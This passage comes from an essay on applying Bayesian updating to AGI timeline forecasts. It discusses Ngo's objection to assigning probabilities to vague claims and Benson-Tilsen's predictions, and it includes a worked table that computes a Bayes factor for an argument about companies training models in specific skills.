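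Some sceptics go further and say that nobody can tell whether the next big idea in AI will take 2 years, 20 or 200. That is already a rough forecast. Someone who thinks the three are equally likely gives the idea a one in three chance of arriving within a few years. To dismiss AGI by 2035 as practically impossible, they would need a reason to expect a long delay after the idea.

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, raises a different problem in *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024). Bayes' rule applies to claims that are either true or false, but most interesting claims are vague and true only to some degree. "The Earth is a sphere", for example, is strictly false but a very good approximation. Ngo thinks people mostly reason with models that are partly right, and that it makes little sense to ask for the probability that such a model is true. "Language models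 don't really understand" is a similarly vague claim, so a forecaster who gives it a 70% probability hasn't specified what she expects to observe.

Benson-Tilsen ran into the same difficulty with the phrase "the right paradigm". He pointed out that AGI will be a computer program, so in one sense the theory of computation was the right paradigm for it, but nobody learns how to build AGI from knowing that. Demski replied by defining the right paradigm as one adequate to produce superintelligence, given reasonable time, talent and resources. Benson-Tilsen also objected that people sometimes demand concrete predictions to avoid thinking about a half-formed idea.

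A forecaster can accept all this and still use Bayes' rule. She needs the probability of a specific observation if AGI comes by 2035 and its probability if AGI doesn't, and she can define both the observation and AGI. She can use the vague claim as a model to help her estimate those two numbers, without assigning a probability to the claim itself. Ngo's objection applies more strongly to splitting an argument into premises and multiplying their probabilities, since each premise has to be definite enough to be true or false.

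Despite his complaint, Benson-Tilsen did make some predictions. He said that in the next few years language models probably would not invent many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on their own, or match current models after training on 1/300 as much data. AI systems have since proved famous conjectures, but his first prediction was about new concepts, so readers could still disagree about whether it has failed. Only the third is precise enough for a Bayes factor as it stands.

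### What an essay would need to state

In about a paragraph, a writer could give readers enough information to compute an update. The table does this for Patel's argument about training models in particular skills. The definition of AGI, the observation and the first rival explanation come from his essay. The date, the probabilities and the rest are one reader's guesses.

| What to state | Filled in |
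|---|---|
| Milestone and date | AI can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs by 2035 |
| New observation | In 2025, AI companies paid to train models in skills such as using browsers and Excel |
| Why it might happen even if AGI is near | Training a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it, and companies want revenue now |
| Chance of the observation if AGI comes by 2035 | 80%, with a range of 60% to 95% |
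| Chance if it does not | 95% |
| Bayes factor | 0.84, with a range of 0.63 to 1 |
| Evidence that it overlaps with | Models' failure to learn on the job |
| What would change the writer's mind | A model learns one company's procedures within weeks, without special training |

A reader at 30% would go down to 27%, or to between 21% and 30% if she used the whole range. If she had already lowered her forecast because models can't learn on the job, the factor would be closer to 1 and her forecast would barely change. Another reader might think that companies close to AGI would rarely pay for such training, and replace the 80% with 10%. Her factor would be about 1/9, and her forecast would fall from 30% to 4%. The two readers could then see that they disagree about how companies behave shortly before AGI, and look for evidence about that.
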